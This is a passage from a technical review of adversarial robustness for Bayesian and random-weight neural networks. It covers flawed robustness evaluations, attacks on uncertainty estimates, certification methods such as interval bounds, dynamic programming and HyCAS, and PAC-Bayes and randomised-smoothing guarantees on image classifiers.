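| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
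| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the original tests allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and used 15 PGD steps, while the re-evaluation allowed 0.3 and used 40. Some of the drop must come from the larger changes, but the table doesn't show how much. However, 0.3 is the standard limit for MNIST, and a network that fails completely at that limit has no unusual resistance to attack.

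Feng and colleagues explicitly don't contest the theory. They dispute the experiments, and doubt that the theory explains how networks of practical size behave.

They found similar mistakes in the tests of a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a penalty during training to make Bayesian networks more robust. The tests attacked a single random draw of the network's weights instead of the average prediction over many draws, and each attack step was far larger than the total change allowed. After they corrected the tests, the network classified 0.04% of MNIST images correctly under PGD with a limit of 0.3.

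### Bayesian and fixed networks under the same attack

Comparing Bayesian and fixed networks under the same attack is more informative. Feng and colleagues trained both kinds on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They tested HMC, dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference, which compares distributions over the network's outputs instead of over its weights. The attacker knew the whole model and used ten fresh draws in each of 40 steps, while the network averaged 100 draws for each prediction.

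The table shows accuracy under this attack, with limits of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 per pixel. The first two columns are for a small convolutional network and the third is for a ResNet-18:

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 6.7% | Not tested |
| Dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
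| Fixed weights | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

All these networks classified at least 92% of unaltered images correctly. Under attack, they all did worse than random guessing, which would get 10% right.

Under a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, the function-space network classified 43.9% of images correctly and the fixed network 24.0%. This apparent advantage disappeared when the attacker took 40 steps.

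Attacks this strong defeat every network, so they might hide a modest benefit. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with smaller changes and again saw no significant difference between Bayesian and fixed networks. In 2021, Blaas had also found no significant difference between an HMC network and a fixed one on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the HMC network had only about 100,000 weights. Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC networks would do better. The theorem concerns infinitely wide networks with perfect inference, so tests of this kind can't refute it. But the approximate methods that people can use on larger networks gave no protection.

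### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

A network that misclassifies altered images could still be useful if it detected that they were unfamiliar and gave no prediction. Adversarial examples are unlike the training data, so one might expect different draws of the weights to give different predictions for them.

Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that the epistemic uncertainty of a dropout network could help detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found errors in this test too. The software processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches and adjusted the network to the statistics of each batch, which could reveal which group an image came from. It also clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they ran from 0 to 255, so the noisy images all looked alike. With these errors corrected, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty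 worked no better than total uncertainty.

For their own tests, Feng and colleagues used average selective accuracy. Suppose a test set has 50 clean images, all of which the network gets right, and 50 attacked ones, all of which it gets wrong. The network rejects images in order of uncertainty:

| Images rejected | Attacked images rejected first | Clean images rejected first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% correct | 50% correct |
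| 25 | 67% correct | 33% correct |
| 50 | 100% correct | 0% correct |

Average selective accuracy is the mean over all rejection rates from 0 to 99%. It is about 85% for a perfect detector, 50% for random rejection and 15% for a detector that always rejects the wrong images first. (Feng and colleagues give the limits as 87.5% and 12.5%, which treats the curve between these points as a straight line.)

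They also designed an attack called PGD+ that targets the uncertainty directly. It spends 40 steps changing the predicted class and another 40 lowering the entropy of the new prediction, while staying within the same limit. The results for the small network on MNIST were:

| Method | One-step attack | PGD+ | Unaltered clothing | Attacked clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
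| Dropout | 83.3% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 75.0% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5% | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |

(The first column can exceed 85% because the one-step attack didn't fool the network on every image.)

Against PGD+, the three variational methods rejected mostly clean images and kept the attacked ones. HMC did better than random rejection on MNIST but scored only 41.3% on FashionMNIST.

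Even ordinary PGD, which ignores uncertainty, usually fooled the detectors. Dropout scored 24.6% against it. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, which moves the image deep into the wrong class, where the draws agree again. The one-step attack tends to leave images closer to the boundary, where uncertainty is high.

The last two columns show results for a more common use of Bayesian networks, detecting inputs that don't belong to any known class. Half the test images were digits and half were clothing, for which any answer counts as wrong. All four methods were close to perfect on unaltered clothing. The attacker then altered only the clothing images, to make the network more certain about them. After the attack, the function-space network, which had been the best of the four on unaltered clothing, rejected almost every digit before it rejected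 any clothing. On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the scores of the three methods tested fell from between 77% and 81% to about 15%, the worst possible value.

This is consistent with the previous section, where random weights helped to detect unfamiliar data that came from nature or from random corruption. In this case, an attacker searched for inputs on which the draws agree.

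### Training a Bayesian network against attack

Bayesian inference alone gives no reliable protection, so the obvious remedy is to add adversarial training. Adv-BNN, described under the second view, was an early attempt. According to Feng and colleagues, Zimmermann showed in 2019 that its robustness fell significantly when the attacker averaged gradients over draws of the weights. It is also unclear whether the remaining robustness came from the random weights or just from the adversarial training. Doan and colleagues reported in 2022 that such training can make the posterior collapse, so that the draws become nearly identical, and they proposed a different training objective to keep the draws diverse.

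Feng and colleagues also object on principle that if training replaces the observed data with attacked versions that depend on the current weights, the resulting distribution no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. It may be a good defence, but its spread no longer has the meaning the first view gives it.

A 2018 method by Ye and Zhu illustrates the problem. It alternates between drawing weights θ given attacked data D̃ and drawing attacked data given the weights:

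- p(θ | D̃) ∝ exp(−L(D̃, θ)) · p(θ)
- p(D̃ | θ) ∝ exp(+L(D̃, θ) − α · cost)

Here L is the loss, and the cost measures how far the attacker has moved the data. Alternating draws like these normally converge to a joint distribution over weights and data. But *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) proves that no joint distribution is consistent with both formulas. For one to exist, the term that links θ and D̃ would have to be the same in both formulas, but the loss has opposite signs in them. The method may still work in practice, but it doesn't sample from a posterior.

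Arce and colleagues propose including the attacker in the model from the start. They describe the attacker by a probability distribution over altered inputs x′, given the original input x and the weights. This distribution can come from a standard attack with random noise added, a mixture of several attacks, or a second network that learns to attack. They derive two defences from this model.

The first works during training. It replaces the likelihood of each label with its average over possible attacks:

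p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · Π E[p(yᵢ | xᵢ′, θ)]

The product runs over the training examples. Adv-BNN trains on the worst attack, while this method averages over attacks because the defender doesn't know which one to expect. If the attacker always chooses the worst change and the defender keeps only the most probable weights under a flat prior, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. The result is a genuine posterior, which partly answers the objection of Feng and colleagues. However, the underlying model assumes that the label depends on the altered input, even though an attack doesn't change what the original picture showed.

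The second defence makes the more natural assumption that the label depends on the original input. The network trains normally. When it receives a possibly altered image, it treats every training image as a candidate for the original, weights each one by the probability that an attacker would turn it into the received image, and averages its predictions for these candidates. If the attacker's changes follow Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, and two training images lie at distances of 1 and 2 from the received one, the nearer image gets about 400 times the weight of the other. The method therefore nearly copies the prediction for the nearest training image. It also must keep the whole training set available.

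Arce and colleagues tested both defences on MNIST with a small convolutional network. All the networks were Bayesian and used variational inference. The attack had 50 steps and an ℓ2 limit of 2, which is a shift of about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly. The log loss in the last column is for the attacked images:

| Defence | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Log loss, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
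| None | 96% | 6% | 16.3 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 14.9 |
| Training on one-step attacks with noise | 96% | 67% | 3.6 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 2.9 |
| Training against a learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 4.6 |
| Comparison with training images | 89% | 81% | 4.1 |

Training against a random attacker greatly improved accuracy under attack without reducing it on unaltered images. The predicted probabilities were still poor. Under attack, every defence in the table had a log loss above 2.3, which is what a network would get by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. Comparison with training images had a log loss of 3.5 even on unaltered images.

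The first defence also worked for predicting numbers. On a data set of wine quality scores, an attack raised the typical error of the undefended network from 0.75 to 15.2. For the network trained against a learned attacker, the error rose only from 0.79 to 0.90.

The standard adversarial training in the table is a weak baseline because it used only one-step attacks. The results therefore don't show that a random attacker is better for training than a strong multi-step one. The experiments also didn't include a fixed-weight network trained against the same attacks, so the improvement may come entirely from the training rather than the random weights.

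## What can be proved about a network whose weights are random

A proof about a random-weight network has to cover every value the weights could take and every permitted change to the input. The first-layer argument under the third view did this, but only for attacks that leave the length of the input unchanged. Other methods don't have this restriction and allow random weights in every layer.

### Robust draws and robust decisions

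In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues distinguish two properties that could be proved. Both refer to a set T of permitted inputs, such as all images within 0.1 per pixel of a given photograph, and a set S of safe outputs, such as those that give the true class the highest score.

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on the whole of T:

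P_safe = P(f(x, θ) is in S for every x in T), where θ ~ p(θ | D)

Decision robustness means that the averaged prediction is safe for every x in T. It either holds or does not, unlike P_safe, which is a number between 0 and 1.

P_safe can be zero even when the decision based on the networks' average prediction is robust. Suppose the posterior contains three equally likely networks and the attacker can choose among three changes, each of which fools a different network and leaves the other two unaffected. P_safe is zero because every network can be fooled. But if a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.1 when fooled, the average under any of the changes is about 0.63. With two classes, the decision stays correct because this is above 0.5.

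The opposite can also happen. If two of the three networks always give the true class a probability of at least 0.51, and the third gives it 0.01, P_safe is 67% but the averaged prediction is wrong.

P_safe describes single-draw predictions against an attacker who sees the draw before choosing the change. An attacker who must choose before seeing the draw can't do better, so P_safe is also a lower limit on a single draw's chance of being right against that attacker. Decision robustness is the relevant property for the averaged prediction.

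### Boxes of safe weights

Checking individual draws can't establish P_safe with certainty, because a Gaussian posterior contains infinitely many networks. Wicker and colleagues instead check whole boxes of weights, in which each weight has a range instead of a single value:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and build a box around it. The margin on each side is proportional to the weight's posterior standard deviation.
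2. Pass the box and the set T through the network together. The product of a weight and an activation always lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of their end points. Add up these ranges for each unit and apply the activation function to both ends of the total.
3. If the final range of outputs lies inside S, every network in the box is safe on the whole of T, so keep the box.
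4. Repeat with new draws and add up the posterior probability of all the boxes kept. If boxes overlap, a correction prevents double counting.

The total is a lower bound on P_safe. Boxes in which every network is unsafe give an upper bound in the same way.

Suppose a network outputs wx, where the weight w has a normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The input x can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, and the output is safe if it exceeds 0.5. For the box of weights from 0.8 to 1.2, multiplying the endpoints of the weight and input ranges gives 0.72, 0.88, 1.08 and 1.32. The output is therefore never below 0.72, so the box is safe. The box covers two standard deviations on each side of the mean, which is 95.4% of the posterior, so P_safe is at least 0.954.

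Adding the box from 0.6 to 0.8, which is also safe, raises the bound to 0.977. A single box from 0.6 to 1.4 would raise it to 0.9999. But a box from 0.5 to 1.5 would prove nothing, because the network's lowest output over that box is 0.45. The true P_safe is only about four in a million below 1, since the network is safe whenever w exceeds 0.56.

To prove decision robustness, the method uses every box, safe or not. For each box, it finds the lowest probability that any network in the box gives to the true class and multiplies it by the posterior probability of the box. It then adds up the results, assuming that networks with weights outside the boxes give the true class a probability of 0. If the boxes contain 95% of the posterior and the true class never gets less than 0.7 inside them, the average probability of the true class is at least 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.665. With two classes,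 this proves that the decision is robust because the average is above 0.5.

### Why large networks are harder

With many weights, a box needs wide margins to contain much of the posterior. A network for 28 by 28 pixel images with one hidden layer of 100 units and ten classes has 79,510 weights and biases. If they are independent and Gaussian, a box that extends two standard deviations each way contains 0.954^79,510 of the posterior, less than 1 part in 10^1,600. No practical number of such boxes would add up to a useful bound. To contain half the posterior, a single box must extend about 4.45 standard deviations each way for every weight and bias.

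Wide boxes produce wide output ranges. The ranges also grow because interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between units. For example, if two hidden units both copy an input between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output subtracts one from the other, the true output is always zero. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it allows the two units to take different values. Errors like this build up from layer to layer.

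Large boxes can therefore be safe only if the posterior is narrow. This conflicts with the first view, in which the posterior should be wide wherever the data don't determine the weights. Wicker and colleagues found that Bayes by Backprop, the mean-field method of Blundell and colleagues, consistently gave lower bounds than two other variational methods, and suggest that its wider posterior was the cause.

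One can avoid the problem statistically by drawing 1,000 networks and certifying each with a method for fixed weights. If all 1,000 are safe, P_safe is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, however many weights the network has. As with randomised smoothing, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and Wicker and colleagues wanted bounds without that risk.

### What the boxes have certified

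The experiments tested the method on networks with up to four hidden layers. Many had been trained in a special way that makes certification easier. This training is described later in the section.

The smallest task was aircraft collision avoidance, using a network with 125 hidden units. For a variational network with the special training, one well-chosen box was enough to prove an average P_safe of 0.8. Networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needed many more draws. HMC produces a finite list of weights, so each box has zero width and contains one network. With 1,000 draws, each safe network adds 0.1% to the bound. The result is exact for the list, but it doesn't cover the posterior that the list approximates.

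On MNIST, a one-layer network with the special training still had useful bounds when each pixel could change by 0.1. Ordinary training gave less consistent results. In one test, the bounds were low even when each pixel could change by only 0.001. In another test with the same limit, they exceeded 0.7 for one-layer networks of every width tested, but deeper networks did worse.

The paper also tested decision robustness on chest X-rays. The bounds weakened as resolution increased, but were still informative for images of 128 by 128 pixels. For a traffic-sign classifier with three classes and 96% accuracy, the guarantees covered changes of up to about 0.001 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the difference between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

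The same calculation can certify uncertainty. If every class's averaged probability has an upper bound of at most 0.8 throughout T, no attack within T can push the network's confidence above 0.8. Such a certificate would rule out attacks like PGD+, which made networks certain about unfamiliar images. Wicker and colleagues obtained these certificates for images of digits and clothing given to the X-ray classifier, but only for small changes, and they obtained no useful ones at 224 by 224 pixels.

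### Averaging one layer at a time

Boxes give loose bounds on an average, because the calculation assumes the worst weights in each box and most draws are far from the worst. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) averages over the weights first, then looks for the worst input. In the earlier example, the average of wx is exactly x, so it lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The box from 0.8 to 1.2 gives a wider range, from 0.72 to 1.32, and leaves out 4.6% of the posterior.

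In a deep network, the method works backwards from the output. Let V_k(z) be the average final output when the activations at layer k are z and the weights of all later layers are random. If the weights of different layers are independent, then:

V_{k−1}(z) = E[V_k(φ(Wz))]

W holds the random weights between the two layers, φ is the activation function, and V_0(x) is the averaged prediction for input x. This technique, called dynamic programming, handles the randomness of only one layer at each step.

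For a given z, Gaussian weights make each entry of Wz Gaussian, with a mean μ and standard deviation s that are easy to calculate. The average output of a ReLU unit is then μΦ(μ/s) + s·exp(−μ²/(2s²))/√(2π). For example, this average is about 0.40 when μ = 0 and s = 1. The full function V_k is too complicated to use directly, so the method replaces it with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. It treats extreme activations separately so that it can cover the whole Gaussian posterior.

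Adams and colleagues compared their method with one that Berrada and colleagues published in 2021, which cuts off each weight's distribution at a few standard deviations. That makes its certificates incomplete. In a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, cutting off at three standard deviations leaves only 0.1% of the posterior. The table shows the average certified change per pixel over 100 test images:

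| Hidden layers | Units per layer | MNIST, full posterior | MNIST, cut off at 3 s.d. | FashionMNIST, full posterior | FashionMNIST, cut off at 3 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 0.0080 |
| 1 | 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0073 | 0.0092 | 0.0048 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

Dynamic programming certified changes at least as large as the cut-off method did in every row, although it covered the whole posterior. It was also faster, averaging 15 seconds on MNIST compared with 805.

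The certified changes are still small. The attacks on MNIST in the previous section changed pixels by 0.3, which is 20 times the largest value in the table. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the best result was 0.00011, almost 300 times smaller than the usual limit of 8/255. The cut-off method gave 0.00021 for the same network, but only for part of the posterior.

Depth remains a problem. Adams and colleagues also tested networks that predict a robot arm's movement. The upper and lower bounds on the average output were 0.04 apart with one hidden layer of 512 units, but 69 apart with three layers of 256 units, even though the input changes were 20 times smaller.

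Researchers have continued to look for tighter bounds on both properties. Wicker and colleagues note that replacing the constant ends of each range with linear functions of the input can tighten their bounds. They also mention a 2024 method by Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, which bounds probabilistic robustness with mixed-integer linear programming. It is unclear how to extend that method to decision robustness, or how to extend dynamic programming to probabilistic robustness.

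### Training for a certificate

Another approach is to train the network so that simple bounds work well. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, change the likelihood so that the posterior favours weights that are easy to certify. For each training example, they replace the probability of the correct label with a weighted average:

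λ · (probability on the original input) + (1 − λ) · (lowest probability on any permitted input)

They set λ to 0.25. If a set of weights gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original image and at least 0.5 on every permitted image, its score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Finding the true lowest probability is intractable, so the method uses interval arithmetic to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on it. Adversarial training can overestimate this probability, because an attack may miss the worst input. The interval calculation is differentiable, so the method works with several kinds of approximate inference, including HMC, mean-field variational inference and SWAG.

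The weighted averages for different labels don't generally add up to one, although Wicker and colleagues call the weighted average a "robust likelihood" and describe it as a well-defined probability. Suppose there are two classes, and class A has a probability of 0.9 on the original input and between 0.5 and 0.9 on permitted inputs. Class B then has a probability of 0.1 on the original and a minimum of 0.1. The weighted averages are 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7. These values can still be multiplied by a prior and normalised over the weights, but the result isn't the posterior of an ordinary model of the labels. Feng and colleagues' objection to adversarially trained Bayesian networks therefore applies here too.

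The training had a large effect on certified accuracy. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, a network with 512 hidden units reached a certified accuracy of up to 75% on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST. On MNIST, certified accuracy was zero after ordinary training, even for an HMC network that had resisted PGD. It was also zero after adversarial training, although those networks classified around 80% of images correctly under PGD. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 50% at a limit of 1/255 and classified about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

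These results don't show that random weights helped, because the tests compared Bayesian methods only with each other. The CIFAR-10 figure was similar to published results for fixed weights.

The certificate also relies very little on randomness. It applies to the average of N networks that the method draws once and keeps, effectively a fixed ensemble. For each network, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the true class's probability and an upper bound on each rival class's. Suppose there is one rival, and three networks give lower bounds of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 for the true class and upper bounds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for the rival. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Because 0.6 exceeds 0.4, the decision is certified, even though the third network could be wrong on its own.

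If the network draws new weights for each query, the certificate holds only with high probability. Suppose the expected gap between the true class's lower bound and the rival's upper bound is 0.2, as in the example. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of random draws falls far from its expected value. Here, it shows that the chance of any permitted input making the averaged prediction of 500 new draws wrong is below 0.005%. This result covers all permitted inputs together because each draw's bounds do.

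### Random layers with a Lipschitz limit

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* takes a different approach and builds the limit into the architecture. Its method, HyCAS, replaces each convolutional layer with three parallel streams and mixes their outputs:

- One stream is a convolution with fixed weights, scaled so that it can't magnify changes.
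- Another uses random filters, like those in the defence by Dong and Xu, with the same kind of scaling. HyCAS draws new filters for each query.
- The third removes fine detail from its input before applying a scaled convolution.

Each stream also has "attention noise", a random mask M with entries between 0 and 1 that turns each activation h into h + Mh. If M doesn't depend on h, this at most doubles any change in h, so each stream has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.

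The certificate applies to the class scores averaged over the random filters and masks. Averaging can't increase a Lipschitz constant, so if every draw has a constant of at most 2, the averaged scores do too. The certified radius is then the margin divided by 4, or 0.20 for a margin of 0.8. The sharper rule from the section on fixed weights, which uses a limit on the whole list of scores, would give 0.28.

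HyCAS also calculates a standard smoothing certificate. The smoothing proof covers the majority vote over noisy inputs, while the margin proof covers the averaged scores without input noise. These are two different classifiers, but the published algorithm returns whichever answer has the larger radius. After a small change to the input, the other classifier may have the larger radius and give a different answer, so taking the larger radius is safe only if the two classifiers agree.

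The reported results are strong. These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with input noise of standard deviation 0.25 for the methods that use it:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 75.3% | 43.4% | 0% |
| Adaptive randomised smoothing | 84.1% | 51.4% | 30.9% |
| Orthogonal layers, fixed weights | 80.5% | 48.6% | 23.6% |
| HyCAS | 85.4% | 56.7% | 36.5% |

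With 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, smoothing can't certify a radius above 0.95 at this noise level, even if every copy gets the same answer. The figures at larger radii, such as the 36.5% at radius 1.0, must therefore come from the margin certificate.

That proof has gaps. It assumes that the mask is independent of the activations, but the paper's appendix computes the mask from the activations and then adds noise. Suppose an activation h rises from 10 to 11 as its mask M rises from 0 to 1. Then h + Mh rises from 10 to 22, which is 12 times the change in h and exceeds the proof's bound of 2 times.

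The paper also claims that a stack of these blocks has a constant of at most 2, but constants multiply, so ten blocks could reach 1,024. An appendix scales down the last layer to correct for this. The limit then holds if the individual constants are correct, but the margin shrinks by the same factor, so the certified radius is no larger than with a constant of 1,024. The certified accuracies need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

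The comparison with smoothing on ImageNet also seems too favourable to HyCAS. The paper lists 55.6% for HyCAS and at most 36.8% for randomised smoothing at a radius of 0.5, but Cohen and colleagues reported 49% for smoothing.

HyCAS also did well against actual attacks. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, it classified 86.9% of chest X-rays correctly, compared with 84.5% for the random-weight defence of Ma, Dong and Xu. The gap is about the size of the standard deviation across five training runs. According to the description of the test, the attacker computed each change to an image using one draw of the noise, and the network classified the result using a fresh draw. Critics of the second view showed that an attacker who averages over many draws can be much more effective.

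### From training data to unseen data

Each certificate so far covers a single input. PAC-Bayes theory instead bounds the average error on all inputs from the same source as the training data, including unseen ones. McAllester developed the theory in the late 1990s. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

As *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) explains, the theory applies to predictors drawn at random from a learned distribution Q, given a prior P chosen without looking at the training data. One common form of the theorem concerns n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies:

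true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

Both errors are averages over weights drawn from Q. The bound holds for every Q at once, so one can choose Q after seeing the data, and it doesn't have to be the posterior. The bound still holds if the prior is unrealistic, but a poor prior makes it weaker.

The KL divergence is the same complexity penalty as in variational inference. If Q puts all its probability on one set of weights and P is continuous, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. The theory suits random weights because they make the divergence finite. For example, suppose Q is Gaussian noise of standard deviation s around the trained weights, and P is the same noise around the starting weights. If training moved the weights by a distance d, the divergence is d²/(2s²).

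For example, take 60,000 training examples, δ = 0.05, d = 10 and a training error of 3%:

| Noise s | KL divergence | Added to the training error | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 40.8% | 43.8% |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 20.4% | 23.4% |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 10.2% | 13.2% |

Adding more noise to the weights gives a better bound as long as the training error stays at 3%. In practice the error eventually rises, so the method works best for networks that stay accurate under a lot of noise.

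The theorem applies to predictions made with a single draw of the weights. A majority vote can be wrong only if at least half the draws are wrong, so its error is at most twice that of a single draw. For the last row, this gives a bound of 26.4%, although the vote would usually do better than a single draw.

Noise can also be used only as a tool in the proof. The 2023 paper extends such bounds to networks with fixed weights, using a result by Neyshabur and colleagues. If adding noise to the weights barely changes a network's outputs, a bound for the noisy network also limits the error of the network without noise.

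### Bounds on error under attack

The PAC-Bayes theorem also applies to errors under attack, where a draw of the weights counts as wrong on an example if any permitted change to the input makes its prediction wrong. Averaged over draws and inputs, this error is 1 minus the average P_safe, so the theorem can extend probabilistic robustness from the training set to unseen data.

Attacks raise the training error, and Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues point out in *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* that this often makes the bound vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing. If attacks succeed on 85% of the training examples and the theorem adds 20.4 percentage points, the bound exceeds 100%. The bound also requires the worst-case training error, not the success rate of a particular attack.

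*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) redefines the risk to avoid searching for the worst case. It bounds the probability that a random perturbation causes an error, or that at least one perturbation in a random sample does. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds, but the probabilities it bounds can be much lower than the risk from a determined attacker. If 1% of the permitted perturbations of an image fool the network, a random one succeeds 1% of the time and a random sample of ten contains a successful one about 10% of the time, but an attacker who can search all of them always succeeds.

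Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, combine PAC-Bayes with randomised smoothing. Smoothing can provide a worst-case error on the training set, and PAC-Bayes then extends this result to unseen inputs. In a simple version of the argument, if smoothing certifies 70% of predictions on the training set as correct at a radius of 0.5, the error under attack there is at most 30%. With the KL divergence from the last row of the table, the error on unseen data is at most 40.2%. (A full calculation would also have to allow for sampling error in the certificates.)

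Mustafa and colleagues tested their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and describe their bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks under attack. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2021 paper's claim, because that paper bounded averaged risks. "Non-vacuous" is a low standard, since a bound meets it by ruling out complete failure, even if it is far from the true error.

They argue that earlier certificates cover only individual inputs and don't show how a network will perform on new ones, but certifying a separate test set can also show this, for fixed or random weights. With 10,000 independent test images that played no part in training, the certified accuracy on all images from the same source is, with 95% confidence, at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured figure. PAC-Bayes needs no separate test set, which helps most when labelled examples are scarce, but its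 penalty also grows as the training set shrinks. With 6,000 training examples instead of 60,000, the 10.2% in the table would become 32%.

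## What a certificate costs in accuracy, variance and computation

Randomised smoothing can certify larger networks than the other methods described so far. But the noise it adds makes images harder to classify, and each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network. Recent work tries to improve accuracy and reduce the number of runs, though some critics doubt that the guarantees are worth having.

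### Chosen noise and unwanted error

Papers on smoothing use "variance" for two things. One is the variance σ² of the noise added to the input, which the designer chooses and which doesn't depend on how many noisy copies are drawn. The other is the variance of the Monte Carlo estimate, which exists only because the estimate averages over a finite number of copies.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and the base classifier picks class A on 90% of noisy copies. The estimate of that share has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points with 100 copies and 0.3 points with 10,000, while the variance of the noise stays at 0.25. More copies bring the certified radius closer to 0.64, its value if the share were known to be exactly 90%, but they don't raise that value.

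The variance of the estimate is the variance of the network's output across noisy copies, divided by the number of copies. Stronger noise usually increases the output variance, so more copies are then needed to keep the estimate equally precise.

For networks that predict a number, the output variance matters even with unlimited copies. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, prove that the averaged prediction moves by less than ε if the attack is shorter than:

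R = σ√ln(1 + ε²/C)

C is the output variance. Suppose a network estimates the angle of a rotated digit, σ is 0.5, and a shift of 10 degrees is acceptable. The radius is 0.42 if the output has a standard deviation of 10 degrees across noisy copies, and 0.63 if the standard deviation is 5 degrees. Using more copies would improve the estimate of C but would not reduce C itself.

Zhang and Frank get a larger radius by also estimating the slope of the averaged output. If the output in the second case is linear in the input, its slope is 10 degrees per unit and the true radius is 1. The formula that includes the slope also gives exactly 1.

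### How the number of copies limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote can't prove that the base classifier always picks A. If it picks A with probability p, the chance that n copies all agree is pⁿ. With a permitted risk of 0.1%, the lower bound on p is therefore 0.001^(1/n). If the runner-up might have all the remaining probability, the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 is:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
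|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. A radius of 3 would take about seven billion copies. Doubling σ doubles every radius in the last column, but fewer images then get a nearly unanimous vote.

The copies can run in parallel, so using more chips can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total computation. In one test with 100,000 copies, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7.1 seconds on a single graphics chip. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take about 20 hours.

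### Trading margin against variance

A designer can also get the same precision from fewer noisy copies by using class scores that change slowly with the input, since these vary less from copy to copy. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that a class score with Lipschitz constant L has a variance of at most σ²L² across noisy copies. With σ = 0.5 and L = 0.2, the variance is at most 0.01.

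The standard procedure counts votes, giving the winning class 1 and every other class 0 on each copy, however close the scores were. This produces the largest possible margin on each copy but can greatly increase the variance. If the probability of class A varies slightly around 0.5, the vote for A switches between 0 and 1, and its variance can reach 0.25, the maximum.

Averaging the probabilities instead is sometimes better and sometimes worse. Consider two images with two classes and σ = 0.5:

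- On the first image, A's probability is normally distributed around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A wins 97.7% of the votes, which gives a radius of 1.0. The average probability is only 0.6, for a radius of 0.13.
- On the second image, A's probability is 0.99 on 60% of copies and 0.4 on the rest. A wins 60% of the votes, for a radius of 0.13. The average probability is 0.75, for a radius of 0.34.

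These radii ignore sampling error. Delattre and colleagues turn scores into probabilities using votes, softmax and sparsemax. Sparsemax sets small probabilities to zero and leaves larger margins than softmax. A temperature setting moves softmax and sparsemax closer to a vote.

Probabilities between 0 and 1 also need a different allowance for sampling error, because the exact interval that Cohen and colleagues use works only for counts. The usual choice, Hoeffding's inequality, ignores the observed variance. Delattre and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which subtracts the following from the average score:

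√(2S ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

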